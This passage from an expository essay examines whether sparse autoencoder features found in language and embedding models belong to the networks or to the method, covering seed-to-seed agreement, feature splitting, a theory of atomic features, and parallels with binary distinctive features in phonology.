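The evidence about sensitivity is less secure than the evidence from text, because nobody has shown that low sensitivity reliably identifies the activation vectors a model normally uses. The researchers also constructed the path between two days by interpolation, so the model may behave abruptly there because the path includes activation vectors the model never produces. Abrupt behavior would still count against steering along such curves, but it wouldn't rule out a continuous path of a different shape.

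We would also expect weekdays to have separate states, because English has seven names for them and none for the points between. The researchers leave quantities that vary continuously, such as colour, to later work. We can't tell from their result whether the curves that Bhalla and colleagues found for temperature, age and years are continuous.

### A continuous quantity outside language

Position in space is continuous, but at least one network also seems to represent it as separate states. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on Dora-VAE, a network that compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional objects. Dora-VAE represents each object by a set of vectors, each tied to a point on the surface. The SAE found many latents that each fire in a particular region, usually a stripe across one axis, even though three graded features, one per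 axis, would be enough to give a point's position. A stronger activation didn't mean a position further along the axis.

The stripes alone are weak evidence about the network. As the artificial circles showed, an SAE with many latents tends to divide a continuous shape into regions even when the network doesn't. Some of the striping may also come from the input, because Dora-VAE receives its coordinates through a positional encoding, which usually converts a position into a set of waves.

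Interventions are more informative because they use the network's own decoder. Miao and colleagues removed a latent's contribution in steps of 5% and measured the error in the reconstructed object, in about 848,000 trials on 53,000 objects. The error typically followed an S-shaped curve, with most of the change concentrated in part of the range. As the latent weakened, parts of the object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere rather than sliding along the axis.

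Miao and colleagues suggest that training favours such states. If a feature contributes strength times direction to a vector, each training update changes the direction in proportion to the strength, so the network learns faster about features that are strongly active when present. This could explain why training favours strong activations, but not why there should be only two levels. The evidence from abrupt changes also has the same weakness as the evidence from jumps between weekdays, because a half-removed latent may produce a vector that no real object would.

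## Do the recovered features belong to the network or to the method?

If a network builds its activation vectors from a fixed set of features, separate attempts to find those features should find the same ones. Researchers test this by retraining an SAE with one thing changed, such as its random starting weights or the size of its dictionary, and they find that many latents don't reappear.

### The same data with a different seed

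An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. Latents have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to match the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, maximizing the average similarity between partners. They matched the encoder vectors and the decoder directions separately. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

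By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on one layer of the small open model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The share of latents with a match rose slowly as more runs were added. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

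Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the latent fires. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trained only the second SAE could easily have missed the court citation feature.

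The overlap also fell when the SAEs had more latents or allowed more of them to be active, and it rose with longer training. It was higher among SAEs with an L1 penalty than among top-k SAEs. These differences may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Runs must agree if their latents are to match a fixed set of features. But higher agreement doesn't mean the L1 dictionaries are more accurate, because the same error, such as absorption, can occur in every run.

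### Which latents fail to return

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which latents recur across training runs. They trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often a latent from one run had a close match in the other 95. They compared only the decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7.

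The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but few latents were near the average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

The unstable latents had less effect on the network. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still worsened the reconstruction and the next-token predictions much less. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases or broader groups of meanings.

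Much of the disagreement between seeds concerns rare latents that respond to details of spelling or punctuation. The unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space, so the disagreement isn't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main axes of the unstable directions in one run also accounted well for the unstable directions in other runs. The SAEs seem to have found the same subspace and divided it differently.

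### What changes with dictionary size

Changing the size of the dictionary can also change what the latents stand for. In one of Templeton and colleagues' smaller dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a single latent covered San Francisco in general, while the largest dictionary had separate latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio. Researchers call this feature splitting, because several narrow latents replace a broad one.

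If splitting continued indefinitely, the researcher's choice of dictionary size would determine how many features a network appears to have. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that latents are not canonical units of analysis, because an SAE's latents vary with its dictionary size. A second SAE can also break the first one's latents into more specific parts.

Splitting is a serious problem when the broad latent disappears as the dictionary grows. It is less of a problem if the broad latent survives alongside the narrow ones, because a network could represent both "San Francisco" and "Alcatraz", and a larger dictionary would then have room for both.

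### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

A randomly initialised network is a useful control because it has the same architecture as a trained one but hasn't learned any features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on the two kinds of network get similar automatic interpretability scores. Even an SAE trained on a random transformer can have latents with plausible descriptions.

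A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar activation vectors each time, at least in its early layers. An SAE can therefore find the direction for "ferry", and a language model that reads the texts where the latent fires will correctly describe it as "the word ferry". The pattern comes from the text, and the network only preserves it.

The control shows that a good description is evidence about the text a latent responds to, but not about anything the network learned in training. SAEs may still find more in trained networks. The interventions on weekdays, for example, changed which day a trained model gave as its answer, and a random network has no correct answers to change.

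### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed set of features could exist despite these results. Their theory starts by postulating a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is exactly the sum of M feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero on any input. The directions must also differ enough that combining any 2K of them with weights v gives a vector at least γ times as long as v, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Two lists of strengths with at most K above zero in each can differ in at most 2K places, so this condition ensures that different lists never produce the same vector.

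Peng and colleagues call the features in this sum atomic. Their uniqueness theorem compares the atomic dictionary with any other that rebuilds every activation vector exactly and meets the same kind of condition on its directions:

- If the other dictionary also has M directions and at most K active at once, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
- No dictionary can rebuild every vector with fewer than K active latents.
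- A dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active latents on some input.

The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries with K or more active latents, so it leaves room for redundant ones.

The case K = 2 shows why the theorem holds. Suppose "ferry" and "harbour" occur together at many different strengths, so that their activation vectors spread over a plane. Another finite dictionary has finitely many pairs of directions, and each pair spans one plane. It can rebuild all these vectors with two latents only if one of its planes is the ferry–harbour plane. By the same argument, another of its planes must be the ferry–ticket plane. These two planes meet in a single line, the ferry direction. Because any four directions in the other dictionary are linearly independent, the pairs that span these planes must share a direction, which must lie on this line. The other dictionary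 therefore contains "ferry" too.

### What the uniqueness theorem requires of features

The argument depends on activation vectors that spread out over the plane. Peng and colleagues call the general requirement richness. For any set of K features, their strengths on the inputs where no other feature is active must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. For two features, these subspaces are lines through the origin.

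Features that are only on or off fail this requirement. Suppose "ferry" and "harbour" have perpendicular directions a1 and a2 and always have strength 1 when present. Three directions can then do with one active latent what two directions do with two:

| Input | Activation vector | Dictionary of a1 and a2 | Dictionary of a1, a2 and (a1 + a2)/√2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferry only | a1 | one active latent | one active latent |
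| Harbour only | a2 | one active latent | one active latent |
| Both | a1 + a2 | two active latents | one active latent, at 1.41 |

Both dictionaries are exact, and the second meets the condition on its directions as long as γ is no more than 0.54. The second has fewer active latents than the atomic dictionary, which the theorem rules out for exact dictionaries, but the theorem doesn't apply here because the three activation vectors lie on three lines. If the strengths varied, an input with 0.9 of "ferry" and 0.4 of "harbour" would lie on none of those lines, and the second dictionary would need two latents for it.

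The same reasoning applies to any K of 2 or more. K binary features have 2ᴷ − 1 combinations with at least one present, and each combination is a single point, so a finite number of lines contains them all. Allowing a fixed number of strength levels doesn't avoid the problem, because the number of combinations is still finite. The only exception is K = 1, because one feature needs just a single value above zero.

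Mutually exclusive features also fail the condition, even if their strengths vary. If no text is in both French and German, every input that involves only these two features lies on one of two lines. Nested features fail because the condition applies to every set of K features, including sets with "dog" but without "animal". Inputs that involve only features from such a set can't contain "dog", so they fit into a smaller subspace.

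Smith's six colour and shape features are not rich, because each colour has a fixed strength and no shape is both red and blue. If they were rich, the theorem would exclude the dictionary of nine combinations, such as "red circle".

The theorem therefore needs features that come in degrees and combine freely. With a million features and K = 10, there are about 3 × 10⁵³ possible sets of ten features, and many of them surely describe no possible text. No real model can strictly satisfy the condition for K of 2 or more, because a limited vocabulary and a maximum text length allow only a finite number of inputs. The condition idealises features whose strengths vary a great deal. When a model fails it, the theorem can't rule out a second dictionary, though one may not exist.

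### Why frequent features should come first

The uniqueness theorem applies to exact dictionaries, but real SAEs have reconstruction errors and probably fewer latents than the network has features. For this case, Peng and colleagues have a second theorem, the recovery principle, which predicts that an SAE recovers the most frequent features in its training data and that an SAE with more latents also recovers less frequent ones.

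Let pi be the share of inputs on which feature i is active. Add up the shares of all features that are less frequent than the m-th, and call the total T(m). An SAE whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers feature i if

pi ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of latents or features.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea by analogy to a limited vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is no shorter than having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". The separate words are worth having as long as each thing sometimes appears without the other.

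This theorem places much weaker conditions on how features combine than the uniqueness theorem does. Features can be correlated or mutually exclusive, as long as no feature is always accompanied by one particular other feature. The strengths of the active features must still vary continuously between 0 and 1, which excludes on-or-off features. The theorem also assumes that exactly K features are active on every input and that the SAE uses the same K.

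A separate version of the theorem allows a parent feature with two children, such as "animal" with "dog" and "cat". It guarantees that the latents fire on the right inputs, but not that they have the right directions. For example, "animal" plus "dog" can also be written as 1.5 times "animal" plus "dog minus half of animal". The latents in both descriptions fire on the same inputs, but the second latent has a different direction in each.

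If feature frequencies fall with the square of their rank, the guarantee covers only about √m features, ignoring constant factors, or about 64 for an SAE with 4,096 latents. In simulations with known features, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger proportion of the features.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector, so that a search engine can find related texts by comparing vectors. They collected about 90 million vectors from each model and trained top-k SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, raising k from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest.

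If larger SAEs keep the features that smaller ones find and add more, many latents from a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, 73% of the latents in the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents had such a match, as did 69% in the Nemotron one. When the researchers compared the latents' activations instead of their directions, the figures were 60% and 66%.

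They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a different seed, which gives a useful comparison:

| Latents | Share with a match in a same-sized SAE with another seed | Share with a match in every larger SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

The smallest SAE had to match eight larger ones, while the one with 32,768 latents had to match only two. The larger dictionaries contained almost as many of the latter's latents as a repeat run of the same size did, so most of the missing latents at this size could be due to the seed rather than splitting. Almost half of the latents did not reappear under a new seed, which also agrees with Paulo and Belrose.

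Persistent latents tended to be more frequent than non-persistent ones, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries with 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in about 80 to 92% of comparisons. But the theory doesn't predict what share of latents should persist, because nobody knows the constant C or the true frequencies, so a share of 40% would also have been compatible with it.

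The same features should also appear in SAEs trained on different texts, if those features are common in both sets of texts. The researchers divided their data in several ways, for example into sources with and without Wikipedia material, and trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on each part. Between 26% and 59% of the directions had matches in an SAE trained on different data. For the axes found by principal component analysis, the share was mostly close to zero and never more than 15%.

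Principal component analysis is a weak baseline for stability because a small change in the data can rotate two axes along which the data vary about equally. Training the SAEs on a randomly initialised embedding model would be a better control. If their latents matched across sizes and datasets just as often, the stability would come from patterns in the texts rather than from what the model had learned.

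Only about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents (8%) in the largest Gemini dictionary had a match in the Nemotron dictionary, defined as a latent whose activations on the same texts had a correlation of at least 0.7 with theirs. These matched latents are unlikely to be accidents of one network or one seed. They may reflect the texts that both models process, or what both have learned about those texts.

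### The return of the parent latent

The third prediction is that if a broad latent splits and disappears as the dictionary grows, a still larger dictionary should have room for it again. Peng and colleagues tested this with three labelled hierarchies, which grouped words by their first letters, cities by country and continent, and species by biological classification. For each label, they chose the latent and threshold that worked best on half of the data and measured the F1 score on the other half. Average scores at every level of all three hierarchies were highest in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

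Words beginning with "a" show the broad latent disappearing and returning in the Gemini SAEs. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which a latent fires:

| Dictionary size | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | best for "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | best for "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | best for "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
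| 131,072 | best for "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | best for "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents an SAE has available for a family of features. Suppose the features are "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every pet in the data is a cat or a dog. With one latent, the SAE learns a direction that is mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and the latent fires on all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and neither latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately. The researchers call the mixed directions "molecules".

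But the main cause of splitting may be too few active latents rather than dictionary size. The dip for the letter "a" disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same k as the largest ones. This explanation fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's findings about low L0.

Molecules could also explain why SAE directions for related concepts form clusters, since "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog" share a component. Peng and colleagues selected the latents that best detected 23 prefixes starting with "a". The median similarity between these latents was 0.14 in the dictionary with 32,768 latents and 0.01 in the one with 131,072, which suggests that the larger dictionary had separated the shared component. In Prieto and colleagues' toy networks, by contrast, the networks' own directions for related words overlapped, so the overlap should remain however large the dictionary becomes.

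All of these tests used embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text and are trained to place related texts close together. The inner layers of a chat model produce one vector per token and are used to predict the next token, so they may also represent things such as position in a sentence or the state of an unfinished calculation. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on these layers next. Seed comparisons have already been run on them, and agreement was lowest in the largest model tested.

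### Could curved shapes explain the disagreement?

Bhalla and colleagues offer a different explanation for why latents change with the seed. If a concept's representations lie on a curved shape, many sets of directions can reconstruct the shape equally well, and each run may find a different set. The runs would then disagree because the method produces individual directions where the network has none. Paulo and Belrose had also suggested that nonlinear features might make latents vary between seeds.

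However, a simple circle would add little to the measured disagreement. Suppose two SAEs each place eight evenly spaced directions around the same circle, starting at different angles. Every direction in one SAE is then within 22.5 degrees of a direction in the other, so their similarity is at least 0.92. With four directions per SAE, each direction's similarity to its nearest match is at least 0.71, so all the decoder directions would still pass the usual threshold of 0.7 even though the two dictionaries share none.

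In spaces with more dimensions, the directions from two SAEs may not match. If each SAE places 40 random directions in a 20-dimensional subspace, the chance that any given direction has a match in the other SAE is less than 1%. The explanation therefore works best if many concepts occupy more dimensions than the days of the week do.

Under the atomic theory, a circle tiled with many directions can't be atomic. For K of 2 or more, the theory's postulate requires any four directions to be linearly independent, so no plane can hold more than two of them. Peng and colleagues suggest that curved shapes can result from ordinary features that tend to be active together. They recorded the activations of twelve month-related latents on all 366 dates of the year. Principal component analysis of these activations, which ignored the latents' directions, produced a curved arrangement. The same analysis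 of eight colour latents across 374 colours also produced one.

This shows that a curve is compatible with atomic features, but not which account is correct. If the network stored a real circle and the SAE tiled it, neighbouring latents would also fire on neighbouring dates, and their activations would trace the same curve.

Gerasimov and colleagues' result about subspaces doesn't settle the question either. Curved shapes would explain why unstable latents stay in the same subspace while their directions change. But the researchers also built artificial data from separate features confined to a low-dimensional subspace, and SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. So the network could have definite features that SAEs can't separate.

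A concept that varies continuously, such as temperature, would allow a more direct test. We could train many SAEs with different seeds and record the temperature at which each latent responds most strongly. If the network has atomic features for temperature, these peaks should occur at the same temperatures in every run, at least in large dictionaries with a suitable k. If the network represents temperature as a continuous curve, the peaks should differ between runs, while the latents together still cover the whole range. The training texts would need to mention all temperatures about equally often, because a common value such as 100 degrees could produce a peak in every run even if the underlying curve were smooth.

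## How did the same assumptions fare in phonology?

Phonologists study how languages use sounds to tell words apart. Long before anyone trained an SAE, they argued about whether features belong to the object being studied or to the method used to study it. Many described speech sounds with a short list of two-valued features. Others doubted that two values were enough, that the features were independent, or that one short list could serve every language.

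### Sounds defined by their differences

The tradition goes back to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose *Course in General Linguistics* appeared in 1916. He held that a unit of language is defined only by its differences from other units. Jakobson, Fant and Halle give an example in *Preliminaries to Speech Analysis*. English speakers make the first sound of "key" further forward in the mouth than the first sound of "coo". The following vowel always determines which sound they use, so the difference never distinguishes two words. Romanian has both sounds before the same vowel, in *cu* ("with") and *chiu* ("cry"). A phoneme is a unit of sound that can distinguish words, so English has one phoneme here and Romanian has two.

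The *Course* calls phonemes "oppositive, relative, and negative entities", but Jakobson argued in *The Phonemic Concept of Distinctive Features* that this description fits features better. In a true opposition, each term implies the other, as black implies white. A whole phoneme, such as the Turkish vowel /u/, has no opposite in this sense, but each of its features (narrow, back and rounded) has exactly one. Jakobson added that in the original records of the lectures, Saussure applied this description to the elements of phonemes, and that the editors of the *Course* had departed from his teaching.

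### Three kinds of opposition

Not all oppositions are of the same kind. In 1939, Nikolai Trubetzkoy, a leading member of the Prague School of linguistics, distinguished three types, which Dresher and Hall, in *Developments Leading Toward Generative Phonology*, explain with these examples:

- In a privative opposition, one sound has a property that the other lacks. /b/ has voicing, a vibration of the vocal cords, and /p/ doesn't.
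- In a gradual opposition, two sounds have the same property to different degrees. The German vowels /u/ and /o/ differ in height, which depends on how high the tongue is.
- In an equipollent opposition, the two sounds differ without either being the plain version of the other. Speakers make /p/ with the lips and /t/ with the tongue.

In an SAE, a ReLU latent could represent a privative opposition by being active or inactive. For a gradual opposition, its activation strength would also matter. An equipollent opposition would require two latents, or one that can take negative values.

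Trubetzkoy thought that the type of an opposition depends on the language as well as on the two sounds. A /d/ has voicing that /t/ lacks, but in many languages /t/ also has a muscular tension that /d/ lacks. Either property could be the one that matters, so the phonologist has to find out which sound behaves as the unmarked one in that language. Similarly, German /u/ and /o/ form a gradual opposition only because German has other vowels further down the same scale. In a language without those vowels, the same pair could be privative or equipollent. The double and single quotation marks in Gao and colleagues' circuit raised a similar problem, because the geometry alone couldn't show whether two opposite directions were one feature or two.

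### Twelve binary features

Jakobson proposed in 1939 that features could all have the same form, with a positive and a negative value of equal status. *Preliminaries to Speech Analysis* (1952) applied this proposal to consonants and vowels together.

Jakobson and colleagues looked for the smallest differences that distinguish words. "Bill" differs from "pill" in the same way that "dill" differs from "till", so one distinction covers both pairs. "Bill" and "till" differ in two ways, which can be separated by going from "bill" to "dill" and then from "dill" to "till". "Bill" and "sill" differ in three. Across the languages they surveyed, the researchers found twelve oppositions, including voiced and unvoiced, nasal and oral, and grave and acute. A grave sound, such as /p/ or /u/, has relatively more energy at low frequencies than an acute one, such as /t/ or /i/.

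Their main reason for using two values was that a listener only has to decide which of two alternatives the speaker meant. Voicing, for example, varies continuously from a whisper to full voice, but a language that distinguishes words by voicing uses only the two ends of the range, so the listener doesn't need to judge the exact degree.

They also valued economy. Since /u/ is to /i/ roughly as /p/ is to /t/, the same opposition can classify both vowels and consonants, which shortens the list of features. Finally, they drew on information theory, then a new field, which measures a message by the number of yes-or-no choices needed to identify it. They accepted that investigators usually introduce such choices as an analytical device, but claimed that in speech the code itself requires speakers and listeners to make them.

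The argument about listeners supports discrete categories better than it supports having exactly two of them. A language could just as well pick out three regions of a continuous range, and the listener would then choose among three options.

### Six sounds and three features

A small example shows how binary features can describe a set of sounds without being independent. English has the six consonants /p/, /b/, /t/, /d/, /m/ and /n/, and three features are enough to tell them apart:

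| Sound | Voiced | Nasal | Labial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three binary features allow eight combinations, but only six occur, because the nasal sounds here are always voiced. If all six sounds are equally common, identifying one takes log2 6, or about 2.58 bits, compared with 3 bits for three independent features that each split the sounds evenly.

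Dependence between features accounts for only part of the missing 0.42 bits. Four of the six sounds are voiced and two are nasal, so each of these features carries only 0.92 bits. "Labial" carries one bit, so the three features would carry 2.84 bits if they were independent. The remaining gap of 0.25 bits is the mutual information between "voiced" and "nasal". "Labial" is independent of both, because each combination of voicing and nasality that occurs is found in one labial and one non-labial sound.

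Jakobson (1960), in *Linguistics and Communication Theory*, mentions a definition of redundancy as "one minus the relative entropy", where relative entropy is the information carried divided by the maximum possible. For the six sounds, the redundancy is 1 − 2.58/3, or about 14%.

### Redundancy in Russian

Cherry, Halle and Jakobson (1953), in *Toward the Logical Description of Languages in Their Phonemic Aspect*, measured the redundancy of a whole language. They described the 42 phonemes of Russian by eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phoneme is nasal or whether it is voiced. Telling apart 42 equally likely phonemes takes only about 5.4 bits, so about 5.6 of the 11 bits (51%) are redundant, compared with 14% in the small example. Russian uses about 2% of the 2,048 possible combinations of eleven binary features.

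Many of the questions don't need an answer. For example, nasality never distinguishes one Russian vowel from another, so Cherry and colleagues left that question unanswered for all vowels. They then reordered the questions so that each answer determines which question comes next. Identifying the consonant /j/ now takes two answers, while /t/ takes nine. Dresher and Hall draw the scheme as a tree, and counting its branches gives an average of about 6.5 answers per phoneme. Dropping the irrelevant questions therefore removes most of the excess over 5.4. The rest remains because the questions split the phonemes unevenly, beginning with the first, which separates 12 phonemes from 30.

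A different set of questions could come closer to 5.4, but Cherry and colleagues kept theirs because it also describes how speakers produce the sounds. For this calculation, they assumed that all phonemes are equally common and independent of one another, which they knew to be false.

Redundancy can also help a listener recover a distinction that noise has obscured. Jakobson and colleagues describe a Russian builder who telephoned an engineer to say that some walls were getting damp. The Russian words for "getting damp" and "turning grey" differ in whether the first consonant is palatalised, meaning that the speaker raises the tongue towards the palate. The line distorted the high frequencies that carry this difference. The builder repeated the word and stressed the vowel, whose quality depends on the consonant before it, and the engineer understood. Correlated words help in the same way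 in Prieto and colleagues' networks, where "December" makes "Christmas" easier to recover.

### Vowel height and the number two

Jakobson and colleagues acknowledged that vowel height was the hardest case for binary features. Turkish vowels have two heights, but Hungarian vowels have three, as in *tar* ("bald"), *tor* ("feast") and *túr* ("rakes up"). The vowel in *tor* is open compared with the one in *túr* and close compared with the one in *tar*.

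They considered two solutions. One gives the middle vowel both values at once, written ±, which amounts to a third value. The other replaces the single feature with two:

| Vowel | Open | Close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| low | 1 | 0 |
| middle | 0 | 0 |
| high | 0 | 1 |

The second solution keeps the features binary but makes them dependent, because no vowel can be both open and close. The dependence grows if we extend this code to more heights, with one feature for each boundary between neighbouring heights. Five heights need four features, and only five of the 16 possible combinations occur. The same choice arises for a dictionary of binary latents, which has to divide a network's graded quantity into levels.

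Jakobson and colleagues sometimes gave up strict binarity to reduce the number of features. Dresher and Hall describe how Jakobson's group merged two features of English consonants into one with three values. The middle value covered both the "ch" sound and the "th" sounds, which have little else in common.

Halle defended the binary principle in a 1957 article, *In Defence of the Number Two*. The Soviet linguist Reformatsky doubted that the principle could apply to the three vowels /a/, /i/ and /u/, since each seems related to the other two in the same way. Jakobson replied that the relations differ, because /a/ is more open than /i/ and /u/, while /i/ is acute and /u/ is grave.

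This reply shows that a binary description of the three vowels exists and that its features mean something. But any finite set of sounds has a binary description, so finding one is weak evidence that speakers use it. We need to know whether the binary description better explains how the sounds behave than another description would.

The phonetician Peter Ladefoged proposed features with several values, including one for vowel height. Such a feature makes some changes easier to state. If every vowel in a language moves up by one height, the rule on a numerical scale is to add one. With the two features in the table, a low vowel loses "open" and a middle vowel gains "close", and the description doesn't explain why the two changes happen together.

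### Separable, but not independent

Jakobson and colleagues claimed that features are autonomous, meaning that a language can single out one feature and ignore the others. They never claimed that features were statistically independent, and they listed many cases in which one feature predicts another, even within a single sound. For example, they described the English /b/ by seven features, three of which follow from the rest.

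One of their examples is a type of rhyme in Polish poetry called assonance, in which *rota* ("company") matches *rosa* ("dew") because /t/ and /s/ are both voiceless. A voiced consonant cannot match a voiceless one. /t/ and /s/ differ in another feature, but that difference doesn't affect the rhyme. This is closer to causal separability than to statistical independence.

The eight vowels of Turkish fill all eight combinations of three binary features, so the features are perfectly independent in the list of vowels. They are not independent in running speech, because the vowels within a word tend to agree. For example, the suffix for "our" has four forms, *-muz*, *-mız*, *-müz* and *-miz*, and the vowels of the root determine which one a speaker uses. The same distinction applies to Park and colleagues' theory, which assumed that concepts were uncorrelated in a list of tokens rather than in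 text.

In 1985, George N. Clements proposed arranging features in a tree instead of a flat list, an approach phonologists call feature geometry. In quick speech, the /n/ of "ten" often turns into an /m/ in "ten pounds" and into the last sound of "sing" in "ten cups". All the features for place of articulation change together to match the next consonant, while voicing and nasality stay the same. In the tree, the place features share a branch and the rule copies the whole branch, whereas in a flat list it would be a coincidence that they change together.

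In this kind of tree, features on a shared branch change together even if neither implies the other, unlike the hierarchy among SAE latents, where "dog" implies "animal". A branch is therefore more like a feature with several dimensions, which a network might move or copy as a unit.

### Does one small set serve every language?

*Preliminaries to Speech Analysis* claimed that every language chooses from the same list of twelve features, though no language uses all of them. Jakobson and colleagues kept the list short partly by merging oppositions that they had never found together in one language. For example, some languages of the Caucasus distinguish consonants by rounding the lips, and Arabic does so by narrowing the throat. Both movements lower the resonances of the sound. Speakers of Bantu languages and Uzbek, which don't have the throat-narrowed consonants, replace them with lip-rounded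 ones when they borrow Arabic words. Jakobson and colleagues therefore counted the two as one feature.

The substitutions are independent evidence for this merger. The rule behind it is less secure, because two oppositions may never occur together just by chance, and a single language that used them as separate oppositions would refute the merger.

A stronger test uses natural classes, which are groups of sounds that behave alike. In American English, /t/ and /d/ both become a quick tap between vowels, so "writer" sounds much like "rider". If features are real, a simple combination of required feature values should describe most natural classes. In the six-sound example, "voiced and not nasal" picks out /b/ and /d/, but no combination picks out only /p/ and /n/. Of the 63 possible groups of one or more of these sounds, 18 can be described this way, and the theory predicts that the rules of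 languages will mostly involve those 18.

Jeff Mielke tested this prediction in *The Emergence of Distinctive Features* (2008). He collected about 6,000 groups of sounds that behave alike, from more than 500 languages, and tried to describe them with three well-known feature systems. The best system could describe about 71% of the groups. About a quarter had no description in any of the three.

These results count against the claim that a universal list limits which groups a language can use. Most groups did fit, though, so the results don't show that features are useless. Mielke proposes that learners form features from the patterns in their language, and that the lists look similar because people have similar mouths and ears. If so, different languages would resemble the training runs in the last section, which share many latents but not all.

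### Evidence from listeners and the brain

A minimal pair, such as "bill" and "pill", shows that a difference in sound distinguishes words in a language. Jakobson and Halle (1971), in *Fundamentals of Language*, illustrate this with New York surnames, including Bitter, Chitter and Fitter. But minimal pairs show only that the sounds contrast, and several feature systems may describe the contrast equally well.

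Listeners' mistakes are more informative. Jakobson cites experiments by the psychologist Roger Brown and a colleague, in which most errors affected a single phoneme and usually changed only one of its features, such as /p/ into /t/ or /b/. This agrees with the theory, but such errors could also be common by chance. In the six-sound example, 7 of the 15 possible pairs differ in just one feature, so random confusions between different sounds would fit the theory 47% of the time. Sounds that share features also tend to sound alike, and listeners might confuse them for that reason alone.

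Comparisons between languages can separate the two explanations. The vowel in the French word *jeu* is both front and rounded. According to Jakobson and colleagues, Slovak speakers who know no other language hear it as /e/, and Russian speakers hear it as /o/. Slovak distinguishes vowels by whether they are front or back, while Russian distinguishes them by rounding, so each group keeps the feature its own language uses. Acoustic similarity alone doesn't explain the difference, because the sound is the same. However, Jakobson and colleagues report this as an observation and not as the result of a controlled experiment.

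In a 2014 study, Nima Mesgarani and colleagues looked for features in the brain by recording from electrodes on the auditory cortex of patients who were listening to sentences. Many electrodes responded to a group of sounds that share a property, such as plosives (/p/, /d/ and similar sounds) or nasals, rather than to a single phoneme. The groups reflected how speakers make a sound more than where in the mouth they make it. This supports the idea that the brain represents sounds by their shared properties. It is weaker evidence for binary features, because the responses were graded and sounds made in the same way also have similar acoustics.

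### Phonological features in speech networks

Networks trained on speech allow tests that are impossible in people. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) examines whether English vowels with similar features have similar activation vectors in Wav2Vec 2.0, a network that learns from recordings by filling in masked stretches of its own representation of the sound.

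For every pair of vowels, they counted the articulatory features on which the two differ, from 0 to 12. They then trained a linear map to make the squared distance between two mapped activation vectors match this count. On test data, the rank correlation between distance and count was 0.75 in the best layers, compared with 0.2 for an untrained network. Networks trained on French, music or environmental sounds generally did worse than those trained on English, so the result isn't just a product of processing sound. The structure appeared only after training on about a billion words of speech, roughly a hundred times what a child hears in its first year.

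The map had up to 200 dimensions, and English has at most a couple of dozen vowels. A map this flexible could probably arrange the vowels in almost any pattern, including one with the feature counts shuffled, as long as the network keeps the vowels apart. A comparison with shuffled counts would show how much of the 0.75 depends on the features themselves. Orhan and colleagues also trained a two-dimensional map, which is much less flexible, and the vowels still formed a shape similar to the standard vowel chart.

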